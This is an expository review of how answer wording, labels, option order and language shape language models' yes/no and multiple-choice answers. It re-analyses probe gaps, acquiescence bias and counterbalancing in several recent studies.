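$B$ is the share of items that go from wrong to right, and $H$ is the share that go from right to wrong. The net gain between Yes/No and True/False is 11 items, but the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. The gain would be very unlikely to happen by chance if 11 answers improved and none got worse (p ≈ 0.001), but it would fail the usual 5% test if 26 improved and 15 got worse (p ≈ 0.12). Only the 15-item difference between Yes/No and A/B passes that test for every possible split, and the 4-item difference between True/False and A/B fails it for every split.

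Ranking the wordings by average probability gives yet another order. The average probability of the right answer was almost as high with the Chinese wording as with A/B, and higher than with True/False, but the Chinese wording produced fewer right answers than either. The ranking by number of right answers therefore depends partly on counting an answer as right only when its probability exceeds one half.

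### One probe score for four wordings

Because the probe's accuracy is the same number in all four rows, it cancels when one gap is compared with another:

$$\Delta_a - \Delta_b = (0.97 - \mathrm{Acc}_a) - (0.97 - \mathrm{Acc}_b) = \mathrm{Acc}_b - \mathrm{Acc}_a$$

All the variation in Δ is variation in the model's answers. The test gives no information about whether the hidden state changes with the answer words.

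A single probe score could still be legitimate, depending on where the probe reads the hidden state. At the end of the text that the prompts share, the state is the same whatever answer words follow, so one score is enough, but the model has not yet processed the answer words. At the last token of the prompt, the state differs between wordings, so each wording needs its own score.

The 0.97 probably also comes from a different set of questions, since Ding and Zhang seem to have included the reversed versions ("does e cause c?") when they scored their probes. The four wordings cover only the forward question, so even a classifier that always answered "forward" would score 1.00 on those 80 items.

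Refitting the probe for each answer wording may change it only slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to detect whether a statement is true. They used bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was added. But probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in very similar directions, and replacing "Yes or No" with "True or False" is more like rewording an instruction than adding one. Poulis and colleagues did not look at the models' answers, so their results do not show how the gap changes.

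They also give a reason to be careful about early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. Ding and Zhang's probe for the four wordings used layer 8 of a 28-layer model, a similarly early layer.

Their own test with five question templates suggests that the answers vary more than the probe does. With a new probe for each template, probe accuracy varied by 0.037 and answer accuracy by 0.188. The order of the gaps differed between the two tests. The Chinese prompt had the smallest gap of the five templates, at 0.262, but the second largest of the four answer wordings, at 0.683.

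### When the right answer is always Yes

In all four wordings, the right answer is the affirmative one and is listed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no question ties the verdict, the answer word and its printed position together, so a change in answers cannot show which of them mattered. Here the right answer is tied to them as well, so accuracy is the rate at which the model picks the first, affirmative option.

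Imagine a respondent who ignores the question and says No 80% of the time. On this set the respondent scores 0.20. On a set where Yes is right for 47.5% of the items, as in the main experiment, the same behaviour scores

$$0.475 \times 0.20 + 0.525 \times 0.80 = 0.515$$

Against a probe accuracy of 0.97, the same respondent would have a gap of 0.77 on one set and 0.455 on the other. Qwen2.5 7B's Yes/No result is close to the first case, with an accuracy of 0.188 and a gap of 0.783.

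In the main experiment, the same model answered Yes to 70% of the items and had an accuracy of 0.500. A respondent who ignored the question and said Yes 70% of the time would have scored 0.490. In the four-wording test, the model said Yes to 19% of the same items because the question had changed. If it had still said Yes to 70%, its gap would have been 0.27 instead of 0.783. The gaps of 0.494 in the main experiment and 0.783 in the four-wording test come from different questions with different answer keys, so the larger gap is not evidence of a worse failure.

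Ding and Zhang attribute the wrong answers to common sense. On these anti-commonsense items, common sense and a general lean towards No would both produce No, so their effects are hard to separate. Commonsense items can separate them, because there both the text and common sense support Yes. Ding and Zhang report one such comparison, for the base version of the model. On the plain question of whether c caused e, its accuracy was 0.312 on anti-commonsense items and 0.388 on commonsense ones. If Yes was the right answer in both sets, as it should be for a forward question, the base model mostly said No even when the text and common sense both supported Yes. Common sense would then account for about 6 answers in 80, and a lean towards No for far more.

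Yes/No wording also produced more negative verdicts in other experiments. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing a neutral A/B question with a yes/no question in English raised the number of negative verdicts by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In Ding and Zhang's test, the number rose 30%, from 50 under A/B to 65 under Yes/No.

A model's preference for one affirmative word over another can also reverse. In a second prompt format that Song and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5, the model accepted 77.00% of the correct arithmetic answers under True/False and 62.00% under Yes/No. When they used the same format but told it to solve the problem first, it accepted 82.33% under True/False and 87.67% under Yes/No.

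### A test with balanced answers

When a test has equal numbers of Yes and No items, a model's lean towards either answer no longer looks like knowledge or ignorance. Villuri and colleagues used a logic test with as many valid conclusions as invalid ones, and varied the answer vocabulary in a much larger experiment. They tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings of the question, four answer vocabularies and two orders of the options.

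In the 90 of these where the answers were meaningful words, accuracy depended mainly on how far the prompt shifted the overall difference between the affirmative and negative scores. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and accuracy was −0.93. The models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less. Microsoft's Phi-3.5, for example, had accuracies of 0.87 to 0.92 across its 18 prompts and AUCs of 0.954 to 0.968. Other models were less stable, and a change of wording could switch a model from always answering Yes to always answering No.

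This is the best available evidence on what changing the answer words does, and it suggests that Ding and Zhang's four accuracies may differ mostly because of such shifts. Their test cannot confirm this, because calculating an AUC requires items where No is the right answer and their set has none. Adding the 80 reversed questions would have supplied them.

In the remaining 30 combinations, the answers were arbitrary letters, with B meaning that the premises supported the conclusion and A that they did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3 4B had an AUC of 0.03, which means it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters.

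### Letters and the options they stand for

A/B questions can differ greatly depending on what the letters stand for. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to predict the winning option in four-option questions, then reassigned the letters while leaving the option texts in the same order. Just after the last option, the probes could still predict the position of the winning text but not its new letter. They could predict the letter only in late layers, close to the point of answering. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model first picks the content of an option and then finds the letter that goes with it.

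What A and B stand for should therefore matter a great deal, and it did in Ding and Zhang's experiments. When A meant "Yes, c causes e" and B meant "No, c does not cause e", Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly on 37.5% of the 80 items. When A and B stood for the causal arrows c → e and e → c, it chose correctly on all 80. If the probe score were the same for both formats, the gap would be 0.595 for the first and −0.03 for the second.

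The correct letter was A in both formats, so a bias toward A would have raised both scores and cannot by itself explain the difference. It may still have inflated the perfect score, because a model that picked A for every pair of arrows would score 1.00 regardless of what the arrows were. Swapping the options on half of the items would show whether it did.

The two formats also test different things. The claim that c causes e contradicts everyday belief, so a model that leans towards everyday belief can choose "c does not cause e" when given the Yes/No options. Both arrows assert a causal link, and the model only has to choose its direction, which it might do by copying the order in which the text names the two terms. The Yes/No version also asks which option is "more plausible", an odd question about a text written to contradict common sense. The perfect score on the arrows therefore does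 not show that the model had concluded that c causes e and failed to express it.

### Other answer formats

Ding and Zhang tried several more formats, which they describe as a ladder from plain language to explicit structure. The figures below are the share of the 80 anti-commonsense items that each model got right.

| Answer format | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/No, with the word "real" added to the question | 0.113 | 0.237 |
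| Yes/No, plain question ("Did c cause e?") | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Yes/No, question about the causal graph | not given | 0.850 |
| Free-form statement of the causal link | 0.588 | 0.887 |
| Free-form answer about the direct effect | not given | 0.963 |
| Arrow (c → e or e → c) | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| A or B, standing for the two arrows | 0.988 | 1.000 |

They take the rising scores as evidence that the failure lies in "the ordinary verbal answer interface" and not in the model's internal representation. But the first three rows all use Yes and No as answers and differ in how the question is worded, and the 72B model's score in them ranges from 0.237 to 0.850. That difference of 0.61 is larger than the 0.19 by which changing the answer words moved the 7B model's score in the four-wording test. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but the answer vocabulary is clearly not the only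 thing that varies along the ladder, and it may not be the most important.

Even the 7B model's plain Yes/No score varied between experiments. Ding and Zhang report that the model got 21 out of 80 right in the ladder, 15 in the four-wording test and 14 in an analysis of its confidence. If it had got 21 right in the four-wording test, the Yes/No gap would have been 0.708, close to the 0.683 for Chinese.

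They also tested whether the models' success with arrows could improve their Yes/No answers. They rewrote each model's correct A/B choice as a sentence, gave the model that sentence, and asked the Yes/No question with "real" in it. The 7B model still answered Yes to only 11.3% of the items, while the 14B model went from 10% to 20%. If the models had identified the direction but failed to use it in their answers, this reminder should have helped more. They may instead treat a question about a "real" cause as a question about the world rather than the text. No would then be a sensible answer, because the link in the text contradicts everyday belief.

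Worked examples with written-out reasoning helped much more, raising the share of Yes answers to 78.7% for the 7B model and 73.8% for the 14B model. Ding and Zhang attribute this to a general rule that the examples conveyed. Because Yes is always the right answer in this set, the results don't show whether the examples taught the models to answer from the text or only made them more likely to say Yes.

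### Confident wrong answers

A model can get a Yes/No question wrong because it is nearly undecided or because it strongly prefers the wrong word. To tell which, Ding and Zhang computed the entropy of each answer. If $p$ is the probability of one candidate after renormalising over the two, then

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one word and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at an even split.

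| Model | Answer format | Accuracy | Average probability of the right answer | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes/No | 0.175 | 0.203 | 0.221 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | A/B, two arrows | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes/No | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | A/B, two arrows | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.073 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes/No | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.419 |
| Mistral 7B | A/B, two arrows | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.177 |

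On 33 of the 80 Yes/No items, Qwen2.5 7B had an entropy below 0.1, meaning it put about 98% or more of the probability on one word. It got only 14 items right in total, so at least 19 of its confident answers were wrong. The 14B model gave 58 answers with that much confidence and got 36 items right, so at least 22 of its confident answers were wrong. Ding and Zhang conclude that the errors are not mere hesitation. This is true of many errors by these two models, but less true of Mistral, whose average entropy corresponds to roughly an 85-to-15 split between the two words.

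They also describe the 14B model as "systematically wrong", which does not fit its score of 36 out of 80. The model was confident on most items, but it said Yes to nearly half of them and No to the rest. A fixed lean towards one word cannot produce that pattern, so something in the items must have affected its answers. It might have been the evidence or how believable each claim was, and entropy cannot distinguish between these.

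Renormalising could have exaggerated this confidence, but this is probably not a serious problem for Qwen2.5 7B. When Ding and Zhang let the model write its answers freely, the share of Yes answers was within two percentage points of the share they got from the probabilities.

### True, Yes and Correct in a single run

Another way to compare answer words is to keep the prompt fixed and read the scores of several words at once. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, did this with six models and 6,084 true or false statements. They told each model to answer with one word, True or False. At every layer, they passed the hidden state through the output layer and recorded the scores of True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect, averaging each word's score over variants with different capitalization and spacing.

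The affirmative words tended to rise in earlier layers than the negative ones, whether or not the statement was true. Lee and Yoshinaga suggest that a model starts from affirmation and needs further layers to suppress it. The prompt always named True before False, which may have contributed to True's earlier rise. A model can also favour the affirmative early and still lean towards No at the end, because later layers can reverse the early lead.

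They found that Qwen2.5 7B, the model from the four-wording test, answered 89.1% of the statements correctly, while a classifier that read its hidden states got 90.8%. With True and False as the answers, the gap was therefore 0.017, compared with 0.645 in Ding and Zhang's test. The tasks are very different, and this classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. Even so, the words True and False do not in themselves create a large gap in this model. The gap was much larger for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which got 50.8% right while the classifier got 75.0%.

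Lee and Yoshinaga kept the six words separate but did not report how often they would have led to different verdicts. Their data could show whether Yes outscores No on the same statements where True outscores False. This comparison would isolate the effect of the word being scored, because the prompt and the hidden states would be identical.

### The missing experiment

To find out how the gap depends on the answer words, researchers would need a new probe for each wording, a balanced answer key and several models. No published experiment appears to have all three. Villuri and colleagues had balanced answers and five models but did not report refitting the probe for each wording. Ding and Zhang compared four wordings using one probe score, one model and one right answer.

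The experiment would be inexpensive. Each item would have forward and reversed questions, so that Yes and No were right equally often, and the texts would vary the order in which they name cause and effect, so that word order did not give away the answer. Each option would come first half the time. For every wording, the researchers would save the hidden state at the last token, train a probe on some items and test it on the others, using the same answer key for the probe and the model. If two wordings disagree on 30% of items, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy requires about 230 items, so 80 would be too few.

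They would also need the AUC of the score difference between the two answers. If accuracy changed with the wording but the AUC and the probe's score did not, the answer words would only be moving the cut-off. If the AUC fell but the probe's score did not, the wording would be affecting how information in the hidden state reaches the output. If the probe's score also fell, even after refitting, the answer words would be changing what a linear probe can find in the hidden state. A single probe score for all wordings cannot detect this last kind of change.

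## Separating the effects of word, label, position and verdict

A yes/no question ties the verdict to an answer word and its position, so a Yes to "Do you approve?" may not reflect the model's judgment. The usual check is to reverse the keying (which of two opposite terms the question names) and ask "Do you oppose?" A consistent model that said Yes to the first question should say No to the second. Huang, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that models say yes to both questions, or no to both, far more often than people do. But a model that says Yes twice could be favouring the word, the first position or the affirmative verdict, because all three predict the same two answers. Swapping the options deals with a preference for a position and replacing the words deals with a preference for a word, but neither stops a model from affirming whatever it is asked.

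### The crossed design

Huang varies each of these factors independently, using 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. Each dilemma offers two courses of action. One does the most good overall but harms someone or breaks a moral rule, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the model was asked to do, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. The large number of trials gives precise estimates of each model's answers to these 18 dilemmas, but little evidence of how the model would answer others.

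Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when endorsing it takes a Yes ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a No ("Do you oppose?"). Doubling each and subtracting 1 puts them on a scale from −1 to +1. If the model has the same stance $z$ in both cases, and a pull $b$ towards Yes helps in the first and hurts in the second, then

$$2p_+ - 1 = z + b, \qquad 2p_- - 1 = z - b$$

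Adding the two equations gives the stance, and subtracting them gives the bias:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Four invented respondents show how this works.

| Respondent | Yes to "approve" | Yes to "oppose" | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Stance $z$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards approval, no bias | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Same leaning, pulled towards Yes | 85% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
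| Always says Yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The second respondent says Yes 15 points more often than the first to both questions, and $z$ still recovers the same stance.

At this point $b$ still combines word and position. To split it, Huang measures it once with "yes or no" in the prompt ($d_{\mathrm{yf}}$, yes first) and once with "no or yes" ($d_{\mathrm{nf}}$, no first). A pull towards the first option favours Yes in one case and No in the other, so

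$$d_{\mathrm{yf}} = b_{\mathrm{word}} + b_{\mathrm{position}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{nf}} = b_{\mathrm{word}} - b_{\mathrm{position}}$$

Half the sum of the two measurements is the word term, and half the difference is the position term.

One ambiguity remains. Yes is both a word and an affirmative verdict, so the word term covers both. Huang separates them with neutral labels, in prompts such as "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." Eight versions of each question combine the two verbs, the two meanings of A and the two orders. Let $Y$ be +1 for an affirmative answer and −1 for a negative one. Let $V$ be +1 for "approve", $G$ be +1 when A means yes, and $O$ be +1 when yes comes first, with −1 for the alternative in each case. The averages over the eight versions are

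$$\text{verdict} = E[Y], \quad \text{stance} = E[VY], \quad \text{label} = E[GY], \quad \text{position} = E[OY]$$

Verdict attachment is a preference for the affirmative or negative verdict that remains after word, label and position are balanced. Half the questions use "approve" and half use "oppose", so a consistent model would affirm half the time and score 0.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

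The largest total bias and the largest verdict attachment belong to different models. Both had reasoning turned off.

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total bias, yes first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word (positive = towards "yes") | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position (positive = towards the first option) | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, from the A/B questions | +0.04 | +0.42 |

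The total for Sonnet 4.5 means that it said No to nearly everything, since its rates of saying Yes to "approve" and to "oppose" add up to only 9%. When "no" comes first, its two pulls oppose each other and the bias shrinks to about −0.5. These figures come from only the 43% of question sets in which Huang's parser could read every answer, so they are less certain than the number of trials suggests.

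Luna would pass the usual reversed-question test, but with A/B labels it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. The 95% interval for its attachment to that verdict is 0.27 to 0.58. Huang concludes that a standard audit would rank Luna among the best models and miss its largest bias.

Oddly, the attachment to the affirmative answer doesn't appear in the yes/no questions. A model with this attachment should answer Yes to both "approve" and "oppose", which would make the word term positive. Perhaps an equally strong bias towards the word "no" cancels it out, or the attachment may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Luna showed no bias towards the negative label when the labels were Chinese words for yes and no, and it favoured "I do" over "I do not".

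The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. In a supplement, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two complete questions, one for each course of action. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Random variation probably didn't cause these changes, since repeating identical prompts days later moved the model's average stance by only 0.001. The cause may be that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Answering yes to both is less absurd in a dilemma with a serious reason on each side than for a factual question, and Huang calls it an assumption that the two are complements. Sonnet 4.5's bias remained after the rewording, at −0.96.

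### Other pairs of labels

Huang tested thirteen label pairs including A/B, according to the supplement, though the main text counts thirteen besides A/B. The pairs include numerals, symbols, marks, and yes/no words in four languages. Huang used five of the pairs in all eight versions of the question, which is necessary to measure verdict attachment. In the table below, a negative label pull means the model favours the second label of the pair. All four models had reasoning turned off.

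| Model | Measure | A/B | 1/2 | +/− | Chinese yes/no | I do/I do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Verdict | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.39 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| | Label | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Verdict | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| | Label | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.28 | −0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
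| | Label | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.25 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| | Label | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.71 | −0.60 |

Luna's attachment is positive for every pair of labels at all three levels of reasoning, and none of the fifteen intervals includes zero. So within the approve/oppose format, it does not depend on a particular label. Sonnet 5's attachment is about as strong as GPT-5.4-mini's with letters and numerals but is absent with plus and minus signs. Testing only A/B would have suggested that the two models have the same bias.

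Label pulls tend to be stronger for words than for arbitrary symbols. GPT-5.4-mini shows almost no pull between A and B but a strong pull toward "I do not" over "I do". The pull for plus and minus signs is in between, probably because they already suggest approval and disapproval. Sonnet 4.5's largest label pulls, for the Chinese words and for "I do not", come from only eight and nine dilemmas, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

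Position preferences are the least stable. Sonnet 5 favoured the last option with A/B (−0.22) and the first with "I do/I do not" (+0.17). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured the first option in yes/no questions and the last in A/B questions, although both effects were small. A model's position preference with one set of labels therefore does not reliably predict its preference with another.

### What reasoning changes

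Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's total bias went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. The effect on individual components was less uniform. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the position term (from −0.13 to −0.02), but the word term stayed at about −0.15.

Luna's total bias remained between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning increased. Measuring only the total would have suggested that reasoning had no effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, attachment rose from +0.22 to +0.32 with a little reasoning, then fell to +0.12 at high effort.

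Requesting reasoning often has no effect because the model doesn't reason. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls and Luna used none in 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens of its 8,000-token reasoning budget. If an experiment compares reasoning settings without checking how much the model reasoned, the model may have reasoned equally little under each setting.

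### Bias is largest near indecision

Huang also measured each model's stance without a binary question, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was, for example from 0 to 10, under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The stance $\theta$, which ranges from −1 to +1, is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative. The answer format had a large effect when the models were close to undecided on this measure, and almost none when they had a firm view.

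A logistic curve describes the pattern:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is how far the format shifts the model, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. With $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) endorses the course 62% of the time in one format and 38% in the other, a bias of 0.24. At $\theta = 0.8$ the figures are 99% and 97%, a bias of 0.02. The model is equally susceptible to format in both cases, but a test made up of easy questions would hardly detect this susceptibility.

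A low average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near indecision on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had almost no word or position bias, so it seems fairly resistant to both, despite its verdict attachment. Gemini 3 Flash was near indecision on only three. According to the fitted curves, it has sizeable pulls towards "no" and the first option, but these mostly don't show in its answers because it strongly favours one side of most dilemmas.

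The curve has been tested on new material once, when Huang used it to predict Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted biases were −0.44 for word and −0.37 for position, and the measured biases were −0.49 and −0.32. But it predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have given a better prediction for position. The curve therefore explains why bias varies between questions better than it predicts which questions will show it.

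Huang also let models answer in free text, which avoids printed options altogether.

### Do models prefer the word "no"?

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both lean heavily towards "no", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, by Daniel Braun, claims that language models generally do so in English. Braun gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several phrasings. A neutral version named both options (What kind of clause is this? "Valid" or "Void"). Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", all answered with Yes or No.

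The rise of 31% to 203% in negative verdicts, mentioned earlier, is the difference between the neutral version and the plain yes/no question. Braun also compared the reversed question with the neutral one and found more No answers than choices of the second option ("Void") in four of the five models. In the reversed question, No meant that the clause was valid, so Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no" regardless of what it means.

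The second comparison uses the wrong baseline. On the reversed question, No corresponds to the first option ("Valid"), so a consistent model should answer No as often as it chose the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times but answered No only 1,390 times, and the other four models also answered No less often than they chose the first option. The agree and disagree questions allow a direct test with Huang's formula. A consistent model would answer Yes to one exactly as often as No to the other.

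| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | No to "Do you disagree?" | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 1,390 | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 734 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,605 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 269 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,476 | −0.02 |

By this measure, four models lean towards "Yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. The data do not support a general preference for the word "no", and they do not establish one for "yes", because "Yes" always came first in the prompt and was always the affirmative verdict. The models may also have had trouble with "disagree". Llama 3.3 70B gave the "disagree" answer 92% of the time, although it had chosen "Valid" or its equivalent in about half of the neutral questions.

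These models do give more negative answers to the plain question, but the cause is unclear. The option that corresponds to Yes also came first in the neutral version, so a simple preference for the first position would affect both versions equally. Either the word "no" makes the models more likely to choose the negative answer in the plain question, or something about the named options made them more likely to choose the first one. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

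### Letters and positions in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions have a similar ambiguity. A is nearly always the first option and D the last, so a model that picks D too often may be biased toward the letter or the position. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, credit Zheng and colleagues (2024) with the first large-scale measurements of such biases. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, Zheng and colleagues found that the letter matters more than the position.

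Many later experiments cannot test this, because they move the letter and the position together. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, a system answered A to 8 of 50 questions, B to 8, C to 12 and D to 22. The system's developers point out that a single ordering cannot show whether it prefers D or the last option. To address this, they asked each question three times with the option texts in different places and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy on a separate set from 85.4% to 90.2%, by changing two answers. D was still the last option every time, so the cause of the frequent D answers remains unknown.

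Jeong and colleagues tried to separate the effects of label and position by testing Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, on the MMLU exam. Hiding the option letters roughly halved the unevenness of its choices, and shuffling the options reduced it by more than 80%. Accuracy stayed between 64.6% and 67.6% in these conditions, but dropped to 23.8% when they made both changes. A scoring fault seems a more likely cause of this drop than their explanation, that the model had relied on shortcuts, since a model that copes with either change alone should not be reduced to guessing by both. Placing the correct answers in the positions that the model chose least often gave a clearer result, with accuracy falling from 67.0% to 53.3%.

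More recent models are less affected. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times per model, once with every correct answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
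|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Asking the model to reason step by step helped in three of the four cases, and GPT-5.2 had little bias to begin with. The smallest model became much worse after five worked examples. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce a bias of their own, for instance if some letters are correct more often than others. Their test keeps A first and D last, so it measures the combined effect of letter and position.

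Huang's A/B questions separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, at least for two options, and neither effect is always stronger. Opus 5 without reasoning favoured the letter B (−0.32) and, more weakly, the first position (+0.09). Sonnet 5 favoured B only slightly (−0.07) but clearly favoured the last position (−0.22). The 2024 finding that letters matter more therefore doesn't hold for every model.

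### What averaging over both orders can hide

The standard way to correct for all of these preferences is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. This gives a fair estimate of the stance $z$ but discards $b$. A model that always answers B and a model that picks at random both average 50%, like the last two respondents in the first table, who both have a stance of zero.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this happens in practice. They gave nine models 18 workplace and value dilemmas with no right answer, presenting each dilemma 20 times with the two options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because the options had swapped places, it chose each one half the time, and an evaluator would read its average of 0.50 as perfect neutrality.

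They call an item locked if the most frequent letter is the same in both orders. They also compute how decisive each model appears to be, as the average over items of

$$2\,\lvert P - 0.5 \rvert$$

where $P$ is the share of answers, over both orders, that favour a given side. The score is 1 for a model that always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one whose answers split evenly. The three models that looked least decisive had the most locked items: DeepSeek-V4-Flash (score 0.06, all 18 locked), Opus 4.8 (0.34, 11 locked) and Sonnet 5 (0.48, 9 locked). Across the nine models, the correlation between the score and the share of locked items was −0.986. As Won and colleagues acknowledge, most of that follows from the definitions, because a fully locked item contributes nothing to the score.

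Some locked items are also to be expected by chance. If a model tosses a coin 20 times in each order, the same letter wins in both with probability

$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.34$$

where 0.412 is the chance that a particular letter gets a majority. That is about 6 items in 18. DeepSeek's 18 are far above this level and Opus's 11 moderately so, but Sonnet's 9 could be chance.

The apparent neutrality of Opus and DeepSeek was largely a product of the test conditions. Won and colleagues had accessed Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, where it had 11 locked items and a score of 0.34. Through the direct interface, it had 7 locked items and a score of 0.66. With reasoning enabled, it had 4 locked items and a score of 0.64. DeepSeek's locked items fell from 18 to 4 when it was allowed to reason.

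They also conclude that the lock persists in later models, because Opus 5 and three other Claude models still had 3 or 4 locked items with reasoning. Coin tossing would produce more than that, so the result is not evidence of a lock. Counting majorities is a weak test because it treats a split of 11 to 9 the same as 20 to 0. Calculating $b$ for each item would be more informative. With 20 answers in each order, a coin-tossing model would have a $b$ within about 0.3 of zero on most items, whereas a model that always gives the same letter has a $b$ of +1 or −1.

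## Asking and answering in different languages

Translating a test changes both the question and the answer words, whereas replacing "Yes" with "True" leaves the question in English. Evaluators usually count German *ja*, French *oui* and Japanese *hai* as a Yes and their opposites as a No. This works well for plain questions but fails for questions that contain a negation, even in English.

### How people answer a negative question

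Someone who dislikes a plan and is asked "Do you not agree?" could answer "No", meaning "No, I don't", or "Yes", meaning "Yes, that's right, I don't". Linguists call such a question a negative interrogative and describe two ways of answering it. In polarity-based answering, "yes" goes with the positive sentence ("I agree") and "no" with the negative one ("I don't agree"). In truth-based answering, "yes" confirms what the question proposes, including its negation. German and French also have an answer word used only to reject a negative, *doch* in German and *si* in French.

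| The speaker means | Polarity-based | Truth-based (Japanese) | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I agree | Yes | *Iie* (no) | *Doch* | *Si* |
| I do not agree | No | *Hai* (yes) | *Nein* | *Non* |

The Japanese word *hai* is usually translated as "yes", but after a negative question such as "Is the law not fair?", the two words can express opposite opinions. A German speaker who thinks the law is fair would naturally answer *doch*, which has no one-word English equivalent, so a German test that allows only *ja* and *nein* leaves out that answer.

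The table simplifies how people actually answer. Linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based, but *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) notes that experiments have found both kinds of answer within one language, depending on the construction and the context. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) gives an English example in which the question "Are you not Moby?" is answered "Yes, I am not Moby." This reply is truth-based, and a program that read only its first word would misclassify the speaker as Moby.

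### The six-language battery

Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies to such questions from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They tested three Claude models, two GPT-6 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.8-27B and Mistral Medium 3.5, mostly with reasoning turned off or set low. Each model judged people's actions in up to 105 short stories (45 in Korean and French). The actions ranged from harmless to clearly immoral.

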